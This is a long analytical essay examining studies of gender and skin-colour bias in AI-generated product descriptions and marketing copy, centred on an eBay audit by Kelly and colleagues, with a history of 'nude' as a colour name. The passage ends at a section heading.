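The average of about two gendered words is harder to interpret. One word is enough to name a product's department, so the average suggests some repetition, but a minority of descriptions like the one for the track pants could account for much of it. The count also includes words that don't refer to the buyer, such as "mom" in "mom jeans", a cut of jeans.

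To find gender assumptions, the researchers looked for gendered words in product categories where the model's input doesn't include a gender or department. They found fewer than 150 such descriptions per model and discarded those where the word referred to a film plot or a musician. In the remaining descriptions, the models assigned dolls, jewellery and household goods such as microwaves to women or girls, and tools, flasks, beer signs and basketball- or motorcycle-themed decorations to men.

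The 43 cases make up less than 0.1% of all 50,000 descriptions. The rate among products that could show the fault must be higher, because the 50,000 include clothes, which the search left out. Kelly and colleagues don't report how many products were eligible, but even if only 5,000 were, the 43 cases would be less than 1% of them.

The search probably skipped most toys as well. If "toys" in the table means eBay's category Toys & Hobbies, about 300 of GPT-3.5's toy descriptions contained a phrase such as "boys and girls". That is twice as many as the search for gendered words found in all eligible categories together. Presumably some toy records have a gender field, so the researchers excluded the whole category. They would then have missed any toy that was described as being for boys but whose seller had left the field empty. The word list also lacks "wife", "husband", "son" and "daughter",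 so the search would miss a necklace suggested as a gift for "your wife". Assumptions about gender may be more common in descriptions of toys and gifts than in those the researchers checked, where they were rare.

### Why exclusion is common and assumption rare

The simplest explanation is that models reuse what is in the record. The record for the New Balance shoes contains "men" or "men's" four times (once in the title, twice in the category path and once in the department field) but the brand only twice. The record for the medium sundress also contains "women" or "women's" four times. Nobody has tested whether this repetition makes models emphasise gender, but it would be surprising if it had no effect.

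The product record for a microwave contains no gendered word, and a model can easily write sales copy without one. Sales copy mostly addresses the reader as "you", and copy for hobby goods can use stock phrases such as "any collector" or "any fan".

Two records in the annotation guidelines, both for the same Specialized bicycle model, fit this explanation. One bicycle is black, in size L, with "men" in the department field, and its description recommends it to men who love to cycle. The other is pink, in size S, with no department, and its description calls it perfect for "any cycling enthusiast". The second description doesn't mention women or girls, although pink is an obvious cue for a stereotype. Because the records also differ in colour and size, the comparison can't prove that the department field caused the descriptions to differ.

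Models add gender more readily when they write about a person. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 texts in a journalistic or humorous style. The models often added a gendered pronoun when the original used "they" or no pronoun, and their choices followed stereotypes, with "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. Gemini turned a social worker of unstated gender into a "nice lady". When the original used "he" or "she", the models switched the person's gender in fewer than 5% of cases.

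The low number of gender assumptions in eBay's descriptions may be due more to the kind of text than to the models. A description of a microwave hardly ever needs a pronoun, but a story about a nurse is awkward to tell without one. GPT-3.5 might well have assumed more genders if eBay had asked it for a short story about each product's owner.

### The objection that the model only repeats its input

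A seller who lists track pants in the boys' department has decided whom they are for, and the model repeats that decision. Kelly and colleagues concede that the model is, in a sense, "simply using the input information". Shoppers also need to know the department, because a men's medium and a women's medium differ in cut and measurements.

The researchers' own guidelines give the objection some support, since they excuse wording that comes from the seller's data. Under that rule, "suitable for boys" should be acceptable for trousers from the boys' department.

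This is a good defence of stating the department, but it doesn't justify everything the models wrote about gender. "Men's pyjama trousers, size L" already contains what a buyer needs to know, and "designed exclusively for men" adds nothing about cut or size. It uses the buyer's gender as a selling point, much as "a great fit for most" uses a size 4.

A practical way to separate the two is to delete a mention of gender and see what the shopper would no longer know. A shopper who reads only the description of a pair of jeans may order the wrong cut if its one "men's" is deleted. Deleting three of the four mentions of boys from the track pants description removes no facts about the trousers.

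Even the single mention is less necessary than the objection implies. The model worked only from the listing's fields, so any department it took from them is already on the page, where shoppers can check it without the description.

The deletion test also casts doubt on some of the published figures. "Designed for women", used once for a dress with a woman's cut, is close to a plain statement of fact, but the search by Kelly and colleagues could not distinguish the first mention of gender in a description from the fourth. The objection is therefore right about an unknown part of the 8.6% and 11.4%. The paper gives the full list of gendered words but only examples of these phrases, so other researchers can't repeat this count exactly or remove the harmless cases.

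### "Men and women" as a hard case

If a seller marks sports equipment as unisex, a model may describe it as "suitable for men and women". The expert reviewers counted this phrase as exclusionary because it omits nonbinary people, even though it covers both of eBay's adult departments and people who write it usually mean to include everyone.

In the table, such phrases are most common for baby items, but that rate is also the least certain. Baby items made up only 0.3% of the earlier sample. If their share is the same here, GPT-3.5's 10.6% would come from about 17 of 160 descriptions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 15%. The rate for toys is much more certain because it is probably based on nearly 5,000 descriptions.

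The list mixes phrases for different groups of people. "Boys and girls" usually refers to the children who will use a toy, while "moms and dads" refers to the adults who will buy it or look after the child. A description addressed to moms and dads leaves out grandparents, guardians and nonbinary parents. According to the annotation guidelines, describing a Yahtzee game as "fun for mom, dad, and the kids" similarly excludes single people, single parents and same-sex couples. The search would have missed that description because its list contains only the plural "moms and dads".

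The omission is more serious when the words refer to people than when they refer to garments. "Available in men's and women's sizes" is complete if the shop has only those two size ranges, but "Perfect for men and women" leaves out anyone who is neither.

*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) quotes a definition from Dev and colleagues (2021) under which the erasure of nonbinary identities may be "accidental or intentional", so good intentions don't rule it out. Describing a single unisex T-shirt as "for men and women" would be a weak example of erasure, since most readers take the phrase loosely to mean "everyone". Hundreds of toy descriptions that mention boys and girls but never any other children are a stronger example, because Kelly and colleagues define erasure by how often groups appear.

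The phrase "men and women" leaves out few shoppers. In the Amazon data behind *The LLM Wears Prada*, 97.5% of 5,027 customers gave their gender as male or female, and some of the others may not have answered. But "unisex", "for adults" and "for children" give the same information in fewer words, which is reason enough to prefer them. "Men and women" is still a much milder fault than "exclusively for men".

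Models can write in gender-neutral terms, but they may reserve such language for particular customers. In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) asked GPT-4o to recommend ten products to shoppers whose race and gender they specified. "Inclusive" and "gender-neutral" were among the words that distinguished the recommendations for nonbinary shoppers. GPT-4o apparently treated gender-neutral goods as products for nonbinary people in particular, although anyone can use them.

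### Captions for fashion photographs

eBay's newer listing tool changes the difference between exclusion and assumption, because it drafts the category from photographs. For clothes, the category includes a department, so the model may have to infer from a picture whom a garment is for. If it guesses "men" and the description repeats this, the text and the record will agree. A researcher who compared them would then mistake the model's guess for something that the seller had entered.

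When Value Added Resource photographed a mousepad, the tool mistook it for a ceramic plaque and carried that error into the title and details it filled in.

Villalba-Osés, Muñoz-García and Consuegra-Ayala (2025), in *Revealing Gender Bias in Language Models through Fashion Image Captioning*, tested how readily chatbots name a gender when they describe a photograph. They used 50 fashion pictures, half from a dataset's "men" category and half from its "women" category. They asked GPT-4o and xAI's Grok to describe "the person shown in the image", and gave Microsoft's Copilot a different prompt. Each chatbot wrote two captions per picture in Spanish, 300 in total. They started a new chat for every request.

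GPT-4o and Grok each named a gender for 45 of the 50 people. All of Grok's answers matched the dataset's categories, as did all but one of GPT-4o's. This accuracy is less impressive because the researchers judged that 43 of the people had the clothes, hair or accessories that a stereotype would predict for their gender.

Only four people clearly defied the stereotype. GPT-4o described the one woman with a stereotypically male appearance as a man, and named no gender for the three men with a stereotypically female appearance. Grok named the right gender for one of these men and no gender for the other three people. Clothes and hair therefore seem to have influenced the captions. But they can't have been the only cues, because both chatbots named the right gender for all three people whose appearance the annotators had labelled neutral. There were too few pictures of either kind to establish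 how much the clothes mattered.

The result for Copilot is more useful for understanding product descriptions. With the prompt used for the other chatbots, it consistently produced captions without a gender. Villalba-Osés and colleagues therefore asked it to describe "the man or woman shown in the image", and it then named a gender for 25 of the 50 people, three of them wrongly. The new prompt changed the output just by mentioning gender, without indicating which gender was correct. This fits the explanation that eBay's models mention gender mainly when the record includes it. The change of prompt also biases the published comparison against Copilot, which would have looked even more neutral with the same prompt as the others.

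These rates may not apply to English, because Spanish marks gender on many nouns and adjectives, so a neutral caption takes more care to write. They may also be out of date. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) report in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* that newer models increasingly describe people's visible features without naming a gender.

Their own experiment suggests that this only partly solves the problem. They collected 316 descriptions of physical features from language models, volunteers and novels, and asked 304 American participants to rate how likely someone would be to say each one about a woman, a man or a nonbinary person. Participants associated 53% of the descriptions significantly more strongly with one gender than with the others. A text can therefore convey a gender without gendered nouns. For example, "Show off your curves" contains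 none of the words on Kelly and colleagues' list, but few shoppers would expect to read it about a man's shirt.

### Guessing a shopper's gender from purchases

A model that puts a beer sign in a man cave infers a gender from a product. *The LLM Wears Prada* tested this inference directly by giving five models the purchase histories of 3,449 US Amazon customers, with an average of 272 items each. The models had to predict whether each customer was male or female and briefly explain why.

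The models' F1 scores ranged from about 0.67 to 0.70. F1 combines the share of a model's guesses for a gender that are right with the share of people of that gender it finds. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5 here. The models had learned a real link between gender and what people buy, but they were still wrong about many customers.

The explanations show where some of the errors came from. Google's Gemma 3 27B classified one man as a woman because he had bought items such as tooth whitener and skin moisturiser, although 17.2% of the men in the data had bought such products. In that explanation it called books gender-neutral, but for another man it cited books as evidence of a female buyer. All five models also associated DVD players and vehicle lift kits with men, but women in the data were more likely to buy them. Some product categories contained only a few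 dozen purchases, so the lift kit result may be a quirk of this sample.

When the researchers added the request to avoid biases and stereotypes, F1 scores fell by only 0.008 on average. Some models now declined or failed to answer, in 2.2% of cases for QwQ 32B and up to 7.1% for GPT-4o. The associations with individual products changed more than the scores did. Cooktops and dinnerware disappeared from the ten products that Gemma most strongly associated with women, but its association between computer processors and men barely changed, from −1.55 to −1.54 on the log odds scale.

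The second prompt, as printed in the paper, also leaves out the request for an explanation, so the warning about stereotypes may not explain all of these changes. A more basic problem is that the two parts of the prompt conflict, because predicting a stranger's gender from a shopping list requires generalising about what men and women buy. A model can fully obey the warning only by refusing to make the prediction. The small effect is therefore weak evidence that such instructions would fail in product descriptions, where a model can describe a beer sign without assuming the buyer's gender.

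## Different selling points and sales language for women and men

The wording of a description can depend on the gender in the seller's record even when it contains no gendered nouns. The experts who reviewed eBay's descriptions noticed this mainly in clothing. Copy for women's clothes tended to praise how the buyer would look, while copy for men's clothes tended to praise the garment. One reviewer contrasted the phrase "comfort and durability", used for a pair of men's jeans, with the very different adjectives in most of the women's descriptions.

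Differences in the products themselves could explain this impression. If sellers list more work trousers for men and more evening dresses for women, even an impartial writer will mention durability more often for men. Kelly and colleagues therefore used counterfactual pairs.

### The counterfactual experiment

The researchers chose 50 products by hand from those whose descriptions the reviewers had highlighted. For each one, they made a second record with only the gender changed.

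GPT-3.5 and eBay's internal model each generated 25,000 descriptions, with 500 per counterfactual pair and presumably 250 per record. Because a language model's output is partly random, any difference between the two records could be due to chance if each had only one description.

Kelly and colleagues then masked the gendered words and trained a simple classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into groups. It looked only at words and pairs of neighbouring words, and it identified the gender in the record more than 90% of the time for both models. If the models had written the same way for both genders, it would have been right about half the time.

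The researchers also examined which words gave the gender away. They illustrate the results with two of the pairs:

| Product | Words that predicted the male version | Words that predicted the female version |
|---|---|---|
| Children's jeans | adventure, toughest, lasting | dressy, fashion, silhouette, flattering |
| Sunglasses | outdoor activities, beach, hiking | running errands, lounging, town |

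The jeans are the clearer case. The two records were otherwise identical, so anything in them that justified "toughest" for boys justified it equally for girls. Kelly and colleagues see stereotypes here that boys are active and need durable clothes, and that girls care about fashion and how they look. The girls' description is also less useful to a parent who wants jeans durable enough for a playground, because it concentrates on whether they are dressy.

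The researchers are especially concerned about "silhouette", which they think leans towards objectification even for girls. But in fashion writing the word often means the outline of a garment, and GPT-3.5 also uses "traditional silhouette" in its description of the New Balance men's shoe. "Flattering" is better evidence because, when applied to jeans, it can only refer to how the wearer looks.

The sunglasses text linked men with hiking and women with errands. Both are good reasons to wear sunglasses, and nothing about the product makes hiking more suitable for men. Kelly and colleagues interpret the result as associating men with the outdoors and women with errands or with "lounging" at home. This is partly doubtful, since people rarely need sunglasses at home and the lounging may well have been beside a pool. The word "town" came from phrases such as "out on the town", which isn't domestic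 either. The contrast between hiking and errands remains, and it matches a reviewer's comment on the women's coat for "running errands".

### What 90% accuracy means

The result shows that both models wrote systematically differently for men and women, but not that the difference was large. If a model used some word in 80% of the women's descriptions and none of the men's, a classifier that looked only for that word would correctly classify 80% of the women's descriptions and all of the men's, or 90% overall. A classifier could reach the same accuracy by combining about forty unrelated clues, each of which pointed to the right gender only 60% of the time. A reader would notice the repeated word but probably none of the forty clues.

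A word can also be a good predictor without being common. If "toughest" appeared in 12 of 250 descriptions of the boys' jeans and in none of the girls', chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference, yet 95% of the boys' descriptions wouldn't contain the word.

High accuracy doesn't imply stereotyping either. If a model mentioned a high waist for women's jeans and a straight leg for men's, a classifier could separate the descriptions almost perfectly, but shoppers would have no reason to object. Evidence of stereotyping therefore has to come from the words themselves. The published words provide it for the jeans and mostly for the sunglasses, but readers can't check the other 48 pairs.

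The masking may also have been incomplete. If the researchers masked only the nouns they had used to count mentions of gender, words such as "her", "feminine" and "son" would have stayed in the text and made the task easier. None of the published clues is such a word, so leftover gendered words can't be the whole explanation.

The choice of products also limits how far the result generalizes. Kelly and colleagues drew the pairs from descriptions that experts had already singled out, and these were more likely than most to invite stereotypes. Accuracy might be lower for a random sample of clothing, and lower again for products such as kettles. The experiment still isn't circular, because the models wrote new descriptions for it and could have described both versions of each product the same way.

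Accuracy figures from different studies are hard to compare. Xu and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4o's product recommendations after removing pronouns, titles and words for race. Their classifier reached 98% accuracy for race but only 70% for gender, with a standard deviation of 21 points. GPT-4o recommended different products to each group, which gave their classifier an advantage over the eBay one. "Electric", "shaver" and "Bluetooth" were among the words that marked recommendations for men. But Xu and colleagues had just 225 responses, compared with 25,000 descriptions per model at eBay, so the lower figure does not show that GPT-4o is less biased than GPT-3.5.

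### Language about the buyer's appearance

The reviewers found phrases such as "show off your curvy silhouette" and "turn heads everywhere you go" in descriptions of women's clothing. Kelly and colleagues say these phrases imply that the wearer wants to attract attention to her appearance. Feminist critics objected to the same emphasis in human-made advertising long before language models existed.

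It is hard to say when an emphasis on looks becomes objectifying. The study's definition requires the focus to be "unwarranted", but people buy clothes partly to look good, so a dress description that ignored appearance would be strange. The annotation guidelines allow a pencil skirt description to add "a touch of elegance and sophistication" but list "a touch of sexy" as a fault in a maxi dress description, although the seller asked for neither. The guidelines seem to allow praise of style but not of sex appeal, although they also list "flattering fit" as a fault in the maxi dress description.

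A more useful distinction is between the garment, the body in it and the people looking at it. "A stunning floral pattern" describes the dress. "Show off your curvy silhouette" is about the buyer's body, and "turn heads everywhere you go" presents strangers' attention as a reason to buy. A language model could promote the dress for its pattern, cut and fabric without using either of the last two phrases.

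Kelly and colleagues report rates for claims about body size and for calls to action, but not for objectifying phrases. Their evidence that these phrases are more typical of women's clothes comes mostly from experts who read descriptions that GPT-4o had already flagged as potentially biased. The counterfactual pairs could provide a better test, since anyone with the data could count how often "turn heads" appears in descriptions of the male and female versions of the same shirt.

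### Calls to action

Many of eBay's descriptions also contain a formulaic call to action, such as "order these jeans today". Kelly and colleagues searched the descriptions from live listings for 13 phrases, including "don't miss out", "why wait", "order now" and "get this".

| Model | Men's products | Women's products | Gap | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 27.0% | 21.5% | 5.5 points | 3.2 to 7.8 | < 0.0001 |
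| eBay's internal model | 24.2% | 21.3% | 2.9 points | 0.4 to 5.4 | 0.024 |

The confidence intervals were calculated from the published rates and z values. Chance is a very poor explanation for GPT-3.5's gap and a rather poor one for the internal model's. But the internal model's gap could still be too small to matter, and the intervals overlap too much to show that that model was fairer.

A more serious doubt is that the gap may come from differences in the products. Kelly and colleagues compared real listings, not counterfactual pairs, so the men's and women's groups contain different goods. Suppose GPT-3.5 used a call to action in 40% of descriptions of sportswear and 15% of descriptions of other clothes, whoever they were for. If sportswear made up 48% of the men's listings and 26% of the women's, the overall rates would be 27.0% for men and 21.5% for women. This would reproduce the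 published gap even though GPT-3.5 treated men's and women's sportswear alike.

These sportswear figures are invented. Product mix could explain the whole gap only if both the use of calls to action and the mix of products varied a great deal, so it more likely explains part of it. The researchers could have checked by searching the 25,000 counterfactual descriptions they already had for the same 13 phrases, but they report no such count.

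The same design can also work for other parts of an advertisement. *The Face of Persuasion* (Aghazadeh, 2025) altered only the gender or race of the people in advertising images and compared how persuasive the results were, using AI models rather than people as judges.

The list of phrases is also narrow. It omits "Elevate your wardrobe", which opens the descriptions of two women's garments in the annotation guidelines, and "Upgrade your little boy's activewear collection", which opens the description of the boys' track pants. Both are commands that encourage a purchase. If softer commands are more common for women, women's and men's descriptions could urge readers to buy about equally often.

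Kelly and colleagues classify the gap as disparate performance because they assume that a description with a call to action is more effective. The gap would then first disadvantage people who sell women's products, including men. Shoppers might even prefer not to be urged to buy. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed 800 Americans pairs of phone advertisements, one made by people and one with AI. Participants clearly preferred the AI version when both advertisements appealed to authority or popularity, but were almost evenly split, 51.5% to 48.5%, when both stressed limited availability. Their comments suggested that they were generally sceptical of urgency. The experiment didn't compare an urgent advertisement with a calm one, so it can't show whether "don't wait" helps or hinders a sale.

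### Certainty and commands in climate messages

A study of another kind of persuasion gives reason not to generalise from eBay's calls to action. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 for 50-word messages encouraging people to support either fossil fuels or clean energy. The main experiment covered every combination of two genders, four age groups, five US regions and eleven themes, which gave 440 messages per model and 1,320 in all. Each prompt for men was matched by an otherwise identical one for women, which makes the design stronger on this point than eBay's count of calls to action.

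Islam measured persuasion with an index that has three parts:

- Agency: A = (H − L) / (H + L), where H is the number of verbs that suggest control and L the number that suggest passivity.
- Certainty: M = (C − D) / (C + D), where C counts words such as "will" and "must" and D counts hedges such as "might" and "could".
- Imperatives: I, the number of commands, such as "join us".

Index = A + M + 0.1 × I

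For example, a message with three high-agency verbs, one low-agency verb, one "will", two hedges and two commands scores 0.5 for agency, −0.33 for certainty and 0.2 for commands, for a total of 0.37. A higher score means more assertive wording, but it doesn't measure whether the message changes anyone's mind.

| Average per message | GPT-4o: women / men | Llama 3.3: women / men | Mistral Large 2.1: women / men |
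|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.42 / 0.60 | 0.66 / 0.50 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Certainty | −0.19 / −0.06 | −0.32 / −0.18 | −0.26 / −0.14 |
| Imperatives | 2.35 / 2.20 | 2.17 / 2.10 | 2.30 / 2.10 |
| Index | 0.33 / 0.56 | −0.01 / 0.12 | 0.17 / 0.23 |

All three models used more certain language for men, and these differences would remain significant after a standard correction for the twelve comparisons in the table. The index was significantly higher for men with GPT-4o and Llama but not with Mistral. No model used more imperatives for men, and Mistral used significantly more for women (p = 0.033), although this result would not remain significant after the same correction.

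The averages for the three parts don't add up to the index, but they do if a message without any listed agency verb counts as zero in the index and is left out of the agency average. If that is how they were calculated, certainty accounts for about half of GPT-4o's gap between men and women. For Llama and Mistral, it accounts for more than the whole gap, because the differences in agency and imperatives go slightly in the opposite direction.

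The index also depends on the weight given to imperatives. Islam multiplies them by 0.1 on the grounds that they are rare, but the average message contains more than two. If imperatives counted at full weight, Mistral's messages would score higher for women than for men.

Even the certainty result is not straightforward, because the list of hedges includes "can". A message to women that ends "Together, we can power progress" gets the lowest possible certainty score, though most readers would find it encouraging rather than hesitant. Some of the gap may therefore arise because messages to women use "we can" more often. The agency measure may also be flawed, since the examples suggest that it counts nouns such as "waves" and "trips" as verbs.

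Many of eBay's calls to action are imperatives, so if language models generally used pushier language with men, Islam should have found more commands in the messages for men. Both results can be true, because "order now" is a much narrower kind of command than "join us", and because GPT-3.5 is an older model. Gender also describes the reader in the climate prompts but the product in a catalogue record, and Islam notes that consumer advertising may show different patterns. Together, the studies support the claims that eBay's models used certain purchase phrases more often for men's products and that three later models hedged less when they addressed men. They don't support the broader claim that models write more persuasively for men.

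The vocabulary of the climate messages is closer to eBay's results. The nouns most typical of GPT-4o's messages to men included "market", "trailblazer", "innovator" and "adventure", which had also helped to identify the boys' jeans. Messages to women used "home", "voice" and "comfort" more often. A reviewer had also noticed comfort in the description of men's jeans, so at least one association depends on what the text is promoting.

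### Slogans for a savings product

The best-known stereotype in financial marketing may be that women need encouragement and men need information. Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025), in *Towards Equitable AI*, looked for such patterns in 1,700 slogans that ChatGPT wrote for a savings product. They asked for about 100 slogans for each of 17 target groups, defined by gender, age, marital status, income or education, with "any individual" as the baseline. The prompts differed only in the target group.

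One slogan for men was "Savings made easy, man-style!" and one for women was "Savings made beautiful. Empowering women, one dollar at a time!" Yilmaz and Ashqar counted words from four lists, covering empowerment, finance, product benefits and personalisation. The empowerment score was 14.0% for women and 3.5% for men. They suggest that ChatGPT may be repeating the idea that women need empowerment.

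There is good reason not to rely on these percentages, which aren't shares of slogans. The score divides the number of terms found for a group by the length of the word list, then by the number of terms found for all groups. The empowerment list has 34 terms, so even if every empowering word found had been in slogans for women, the formula as printed would give at most 1/34, or 2.9%, not 14.0%.

The scores are also suspiciously regular. Women score about four times as high as men on all four lists, and nonbinary people have exactly the same scores as men. The scores of the three age groups are in a ratio of 5 to 3 to 2 on every list, and those of the three income groups are in a ratio of 6 to 3 to 1. Counts of unrelated words would hardly ever have the same ratios on every list, so something in the calculation probably produced them.

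The paper's discussion of its graphs also contradicts the scores. Financial terms are described as more common for men, but women have the higher score in the table. Only the empowerment finding is in the same direction in both, and the example slogans fit it. The study is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT used more empowerment language for women, and no evidence of how much more.

Research suggests that newer models still show this general tendency, although the evidence comes from career advice, not advertising. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested four leading models on job candidates who were about to negotiate. The models recommended lower salary targets to women than to equivalent men. They also gave higher priority to flexibility, caregiving and well-being for women, and to pay, mobility and advancement for men. Like eBay's models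 with the jeans, they changed their emphasis when only the gender changed.

### The defence that this is ordinary marketing

Marketers could reply that their job is to fit a message to its audience. *Calculators for women?*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, criticises gendered labels but still calls targeting segments of the population "marketing 101". If women on average care more than men about a flattering cut, a description that mentions the cut helps both the buyer and the seller. On this view, the counterfactual experiment shows only that language models have learned how to sell.

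Buyers may, on average, want different things from women's clothes than from men's, but nobody has tested whether describing girls' jeans as "toughest" would sell more of them than describing them as "flattering".

But eBay's models weren't tailoring their text to a person, because the department they received doesn't show whether the buyer hikes or cares about fashion. The buyer may not even be the wearer, as with most children's jeans. A shop assistant can tailor advice by recommending sunglasses for hiking to a customer who mentions a mountain holiday, but would be guessing if they recommended them for hiking to every man and for errands to every woman.

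The benefits of tailoring are also uncertain when a model has much more information than a department. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which messages tailored to people's personality or values beat generic ones, and other large studies that found little advantage over a strong generic prompt. Meguellati and colleagues showed 400 people one-line phone advertisements, some written by GPT-3.5 and some by people. For GPT-3.5's advertisement aimed at people high in openness, the intended audience rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for everyone else. Its advertisement for people high in neuroticism scored 3.77 with its intended audience and 4.15 with others, a difference that could be due to chance. If tailoring to a measured personality trait works only some of the time, tailoring to a catalogue field is unlikely to do better.

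Gendered sales language may even drive buyers away. *Calculators for Women* (Kim, Barasz and colleagues, 2023) found that consumers avoid products whose appeal to their identity evokes a stereotype about a marginalised group. The paper attributes this to "categorization threat", the feeling of being reduced against one's will to a single identity. In one experiment, participants chose between a green and a purple calculator. UVA Darden School of Business' *Identity-Based Alienation* reports that more women preferred the purple one when it had no label. The colour stereotype was thus true on average, but women were half as likely to choose the purple calculator when it was labelled "for women", according to Esade.

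This evidence applies most directly to the phrases "designed for women" and "designed exclusively for men", which resemble the calculator's label, and less well to differences in selling points. A parent who reads that a girl's jeans are flattering doesn't see the boys' version, which calls the same jeans "toughest". Without that comparison, the description may not feel like a stereotype, so the seller could lose no sales and receive no complaints.

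Kim and colleagues also found that labelling a shampoo as sulphate-free for Black women, who benefit from that formulation, made it more attractive to them because the label reflected a practical need. Similarly, Caruelle reports in Science Norway that people considered protein-rich crisps "for men" more legitimate than spicy ones, because protein suggests a biological need while spice suggests only a stereotype about taste.

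This criterion separates the acceptable differences in eBay's descriptions from the rest fairly well. Descriptions of men's and women's clothes may differ on cut and sizing because the clothes themselves do. Durable jeans are useful to any active child. If a seller enters "polarised" or "sport" as an aspect of sunglasses, it is reasonable for the description to mention hiking, whether the sunglasses are men's or women's.

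## Assumptions about skin colour

A description of a shirt's colour can include a claim about the buyer's skin. One generated description that expert reviewers read for Kelly and colleagues contained the claim that a shirt's colour "will complement your skin tone". Kelly and colleagues mention the phrase once, as an exclusionary norm that deserves further research, but they didn't count such claims.

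### Three kinds of claim

The shirt description promises every reader that the colour will suit them. Like "all shapes and sizes", it promises too much, because no colour suits everybody equally well, but it doesn't present any particular skin as normal. The promise is also harder to test than a claim about fit, since people disagree about which colours look good together, and a buyer who dislikes the effect can still wear the shirt. "Exclusionary norm" therefore seems too strong a label for flattery that is merely inaccurate for some readers.

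Using a colour name such as "nude" or "flesh-coloured" for a pale beige implies that bare skin is pale, which leaves out everyone with darker skin. This is an exclusionary norm even under Gallegos and colleagues' narrower definition, because it treats a dominant group's skin as normal.

Praising lighter skin, as advertisements for "fairness" creams do, ranks skin colours instead of treating one as the default. A description that links lighter skin to beauty or success is stereotyping. Prejudice in favour of lighter skin is called colourism.

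### What researchers have measured

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an audit of skin colour in AI-generated fashion or cosmetics copy. Among the nearest studies, *BeautyGuard* (2025) proposes a system for checking that beauty technology complies with the rules. It discusses generated descriptions of cosmetics, but the bias it reports in them concerns gender. Yilmaz and Ashqar generated savings slogans for 17 target groups, none of them defined by race or skin colour.

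Xu and colleagues varied race when they asked GPT-4o for product recommendations, with 45 responses for each of five races. "Body", "oil", "hair" and "beard" were among the words that distinguished the recommendations for Black shoppers, while "headphones" and "smartwatch" distinguished those for white shoppers. Recommending grooming products isn't a stereotype in itself, since some suit particular kinds of hair, but it becomes one if they replace the electronics that white shoppers get. However, race is not the same as skin colour, and these prompts included the shopper's race, while the product record for a shirt normally doesn't.

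There is more research on images than on text. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) used two commercial models to generate 3,200 images from prompts such as "a person". A face classifier labelled more than 96% of the people white.

### How "nude" became a colour name

Flesh-coloured stockings became fashionable in the 1920s, when skirts grew shorter and pale silk replaced black wool, according to *10 ways to 1920s style* (2013) on the blog Crinoline Robot. Advertisements from the time gave the blogger the impression that the shade was meant to go with the outfit as well as the leg. Manufacturers could dye nylon in many colours from the late 1930s, but few made or advertised products for people of colour, as a Google Arts & Culture exhibit notes. The Chicago brand Sugar & Spice designed hosiery for Black women in the 1970s.

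Crayola's "flesh" crayon shows most clearly what such a name can do. Consumer Reports' *Nude Gets a Makeover* recounts that in 1961 June Moss-Handler, a doctoral student in education, saw white kindergarten children mock Black classmates for not having flesh, because their classmates' skin didn't match the crayon. She wrote to the company, which renamed the crayon "peach" in 1962. Few readers would conclude from "all shapes and sizes" that some people don't count, as the white children did from the crayon's name.

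"Nude" kept its narrow meaning for longer. W24's *Who's 'nude'?* reports that fashion shows, shops and magazines usually used the word for a champagne or sand shade, although some designers used it more broadly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nude lingerie for women of color creates buzz* (2014) found that an online search for nude lingerie still mostly turned up a light, peachy beige. The article was about Nubian Skin, a London company that had just started selling underwear in four darker shades.

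Brands offered few shades partly for commercial reasons. The Business of Fashion's *When Nude Is Only Nude for Some People* quotes a lingerie maker who says that factories require large minimum orders, so every extra shade risks leaving the brand with unsold stock. This explains why a brand might make only one skin-coloured bra, but not why it would call the bra "nude" instead of "beige".

Merriam-Webster defined "nude" as "having the color of a white person's skin" until 2015, when Luis Torres, a student at Ithaca College, started a campaign that drew 820 supportive comments, according to the college newspaper The Ithacan. Merriam-Webster conceded that its wording was "inappropriately narrow", according to Fox 5 DC's *Merriam-Webster changes 'nude' definition after online push*. The new definition referred to the wearer's own skin tones, but its only examples were "pale beige or tan". The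 later entry, Merriam-Webster's *nude*, omits them.

The American Heritage Dictionary also defines *nude* by the wearer's skin, and lists brown beside pinkish beige and tan. Dictionary.com marks the old colour sense as offensive and adds a new one that covers any human skin colour. The word can therefore mean a pale beige, the colour of a particular wearer's skin, or the colour of anybody's skin. In the second sense, a shop can't truthfully call a bra nude without knowing who will wear it.

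The British retailer Marks & Spencer admitted that its use of "nude" and "neutral" had been "inconsistent and inadequate for all ethnicities", according to Wightman-Stone in *Marks and Spencer launches inclusive skin tone lingerie line*, and introduced five shades with names such as Opaline and Topaz. By April 2022 it had replaced "nude" across its products, as Ng (2022) reported in *M&S replaces 'nude' shade from all product ranges*. The old shade names listed by Her.ie include cocoa, tobacco and cinnamon, so Marks & Spencer had already been selling darker colours but had reserved "nude" for a pale one.

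### A count of shade names

The Pudding's *The Naked Truth* (2021) provides a reliable count of shade names in cosmetics. The Pudding collected 6,816 shades of foundation and other complexion products, from 107 brands, on the US websites of Sephora and Ulta in January 2021. Of the 5,307 shades named in words, 110 contained "nude", and most of those were light or medium.

Brands make fewer dark shades in general, which could produce the same pattern. The Pudding therefore compared the 110 "nude" shades with all 5,307 shades. If brands had used "nude" evenly, there would have been fewer medium "nude" shades and many more dark ones. NudeStix alone accounts for many of the existing dark "nude" shades because it calls every shade of one foundation "nude", so the imbalance among the other brands must be greater.

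The article shows the imbalance in a chart but gives no figure for it, and it counts shades rather than sales. The count is still more reliable than most in this field, because finding the word "nude" in a name takes no judgement. Other categories, such as complimentary names, required manual sorting. Fifteen brands used complimentary words such as "perfect" or "classic" in their shade names, but only two of them did so for their deepest shades. Dark shades were more likely to be named after a food or drink, such as "mocha" or "espresso".

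The Pudding also found that 126 of 130 products with numbered shades start from the light end. By contrast, the clothing company gc2b sells chest binders in five nude shades, and "Nude No. 1" is the darkest.

### A "nude" bra

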